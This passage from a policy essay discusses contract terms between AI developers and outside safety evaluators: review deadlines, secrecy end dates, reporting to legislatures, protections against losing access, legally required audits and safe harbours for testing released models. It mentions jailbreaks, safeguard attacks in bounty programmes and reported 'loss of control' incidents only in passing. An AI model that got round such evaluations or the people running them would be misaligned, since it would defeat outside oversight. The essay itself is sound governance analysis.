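Without a deadline for review, a developer can block a paper by not answering. A contract could give the developer 20 business days to request redactions and treat silence as consent. The developer's main risk is that someone misses an email and a trade secret is published. To reduce that risk, the contract could require a reminder, or allow only the conclusions, not the technical details, to be published if the developer doesn't reply.

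Developers already expect evaluators to work much faster than that. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, independent evaluators often need at least 20. A developer can probably read a report in 20 business days if it expects SecureBio to test a new model in four.

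An end date for secrecy deals with findings that were sensitive once but no longer are. OpenAI's researcher terms use two years, which is a long time for an answer from a model that nobody runs any more. A contract could instead set the date according to the kind of information:

- a jailbreak, once the developer has fixed it and checked that it doesn't work on its other models;
- a failure in an unreleased checkpoint, six months after the finished model comes out;
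- a training method, when it stops being a trade secret;
- a recipe for a weapon, never.

Under such a clause, the virologist could say in December that the March checkpoint had given a dangerous answer and that the version released in June refused. A developer might object that competitors would learn how well its safety training works, or that attackers would try the old question on its next model. The six-month delay gives the developer time to prepare for both, but wouldn't let it keep the failure secret permanently.

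### Regulators, legislatures and new clients

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to ban NDA terms that appear to forbid protected reports. Developers could fix this themselves by adding a sentence that lets experts give information to a regulator or legislature without telling the company, even if nobody has asked for it. HumanSignal's terms already allow this for government agencies. No tester's or vendor's contract that has become public seems to allow it for a witness who volunteers to testify.

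Legislatures pose a bigger risk to developers than regulators do, because they hold public hearings and many people see their documents. The clause could require the expert to submit trade secrets and dangerous details in confidence, and let her speak publicly about everything else. A committee would then hear that a model failed an important test without putting those secrets or details in the public record.

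This exception could soon matter. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state's lawyers can try to subpoena an evaluator who knows about one of those incidents, but only if they know who she is. If her contract included the exception, she could contact them herself.

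A clause letting experts reuse test material that contains none of the developer's information would mostly help individuals. The physician with 200 rubrics would save five weeks of rewriting. But the developer would lose exclusive use of work it had paid for, and the questions might leak into another company's training data. The developer could allow reuse only for public bodies and nonprofits that agreed to keep the questions secret. It could also offer more money for exclusive rights, and the physician could decide whether that was worth the extra work.

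### Publishing the terms and keeping access

Evaluators can disclose the conditions of their work without publishing the whole contract. AEF-1 lists questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest, and SecureBio disclosed in its answers that it had four days with Astra. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

Developers have a reason to resist publishing their contract terms, though they may not want to admit it. If Apollo's right to explain redactions is public, Transluce and every later evaluator can ask for the same right. This would weaken developers' bargaining position, and much of the benefit to experts comes from that. The published terms can still leave out prices and launch dates.

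The hardest term to write is one that protects evaluators from losing access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract can forbid a developer from ending a project because of an unfavourable finding, and require the developer to give written reasons if it ends one early. The developer would still need the right to remove an evaluator who leaked secrets or did poor work.

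Even with that clause, a developer could decline to offer another project. Apollo's and Transluce's first projects at OpenAI are short, so the company can wait for either to end. Longer agreements would help, as would having a neutral body choose the evaluator, but developers currently have no duty to accept either measure.

### Audits required by law

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks only laws that require outside evaluations, and specify how extensive they must be, will change that. California dropped such a requirement from SB 53, and the EU recommends outside evaluation but does not always require it. In Illinois, SB 315 will require audits from 2028.

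A legal duty to hire an auditor would help because a developer that disliked one auditor's report would still have to hire another. But if the developer chooses the auditor and writes the contract, it can look for someone less troublesome. To protect what auditors can say, a law would have to set out what they must publish and override any contract that forbids it.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it says the comparison is imperfect. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, so the examiners are more independent than METR. But examiners report to a regulator with power over the bank, and their findings about individual banks are mostly confidential. The comparison therefore supports giving evaluators deep access much better than it supports public reports.

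One compromise is to follow financial auditors, who publish an opinion in a standard form and keep most of the evidence private. An AI auditor could do the same and add a grade for how thorough the audit was. One proposed scale, the AI Assurance Levels, has four grades, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A reader who saw the lowest grade would know not to treat a favourable opinion as proof that the model was safe.

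There may not be enough auditors. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom lobbies for independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. If several states required audits, these organisations could demand better terms. But the shortage would also attract consulting firms that sell other services to the same developers, which would make the evaluators' condition on outside business even more important.

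### Testing released models without an NDA

Outsiders can avoid the NDA by testing a model already on sale. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers asked developers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith safety research. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that they also wanted direct channels for reporting flaws, so researchers wouldn't have to embarrass companies on social media to get a response.

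These researchers had no NDA, but they had to accept the terms of use. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* explains that the terms of several large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, often prohibited research into a model's weaknesses. A company could sue a researcher, and there was no formal way to appeal a suspended account. Losing the account could also end other research that depended on it.

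Developers have since met some of these demands. OpenAI says that independent testers of released models may publish without asking, but a tester who had to break the terms of use to get her results could still lose her account. Bounty programmes let participants attack safeguards but require them to sign an NDA. The 2024 letter evidently didn't settle the matter, since Hurel and colleagues were still recommending legal protection for good-faith research in 2026.

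A developer that offers a safe harbour loses some control, because criminals may claim to be researchers. The terms can require testers to report dangerous flaws privately first and to avoid other users' data. Even a generous safe harbour wouldn't help the virologist with her March answer, because she can't buy access to a checkpoint that OpenAI never released.

It suits the cardiologist much better. If she wants to publish a study of how a chatbot handles heart attacks, she can open an ordinary account and ask the chatbot about symptoms, which is unlikely to break the terms of use. She should do this before she accepts grading work on the same model, because otherwise the developer could say that she used confidential information to choose her questions.

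### Do these gains reach the physician?

Individual experts mostly haven't won such terms so far. METR and Apollo negotiated theirs with developers that wanted the evaluators' names on a report. A physician hired through a data vendor isn't chosen for her reputation, and the developer may not know who she is. Even organisations need approval to publish if they are new evaluators at Anthropic's first level of access.

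Some of the eight terms would be easy to extend to the physician because they don't require individual negotiation. An end date, an exception for regulators and legislatures, freedom to use general skills, and permission to show others the contract could go into a standard form. Mercor refuses to amend its agreement for individuals, so a single physician has no bargaining power, but one change to the form could help a very large number of experts.

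Redaction rights take more work, though perhaps not much. Suppose a developer has 200 physicians grading answers, and one in ten sends it a draft each year. At four hours per draft, review would take 80 hours a year, or two working weeks. The developer could save some of that time by letting physicians publish results from released models without review, as OpenAI's researcher terms already allow for non-commercial academic work.

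Vendors can't make most of these changes alone, because their own contracts with developers require secrecy. Mercor would need its customers' agreement to give its experts a right to publish. A physician who is refused better terms usually can't see the contract between the vendor and the developer, so she can't tell which company is responsible.
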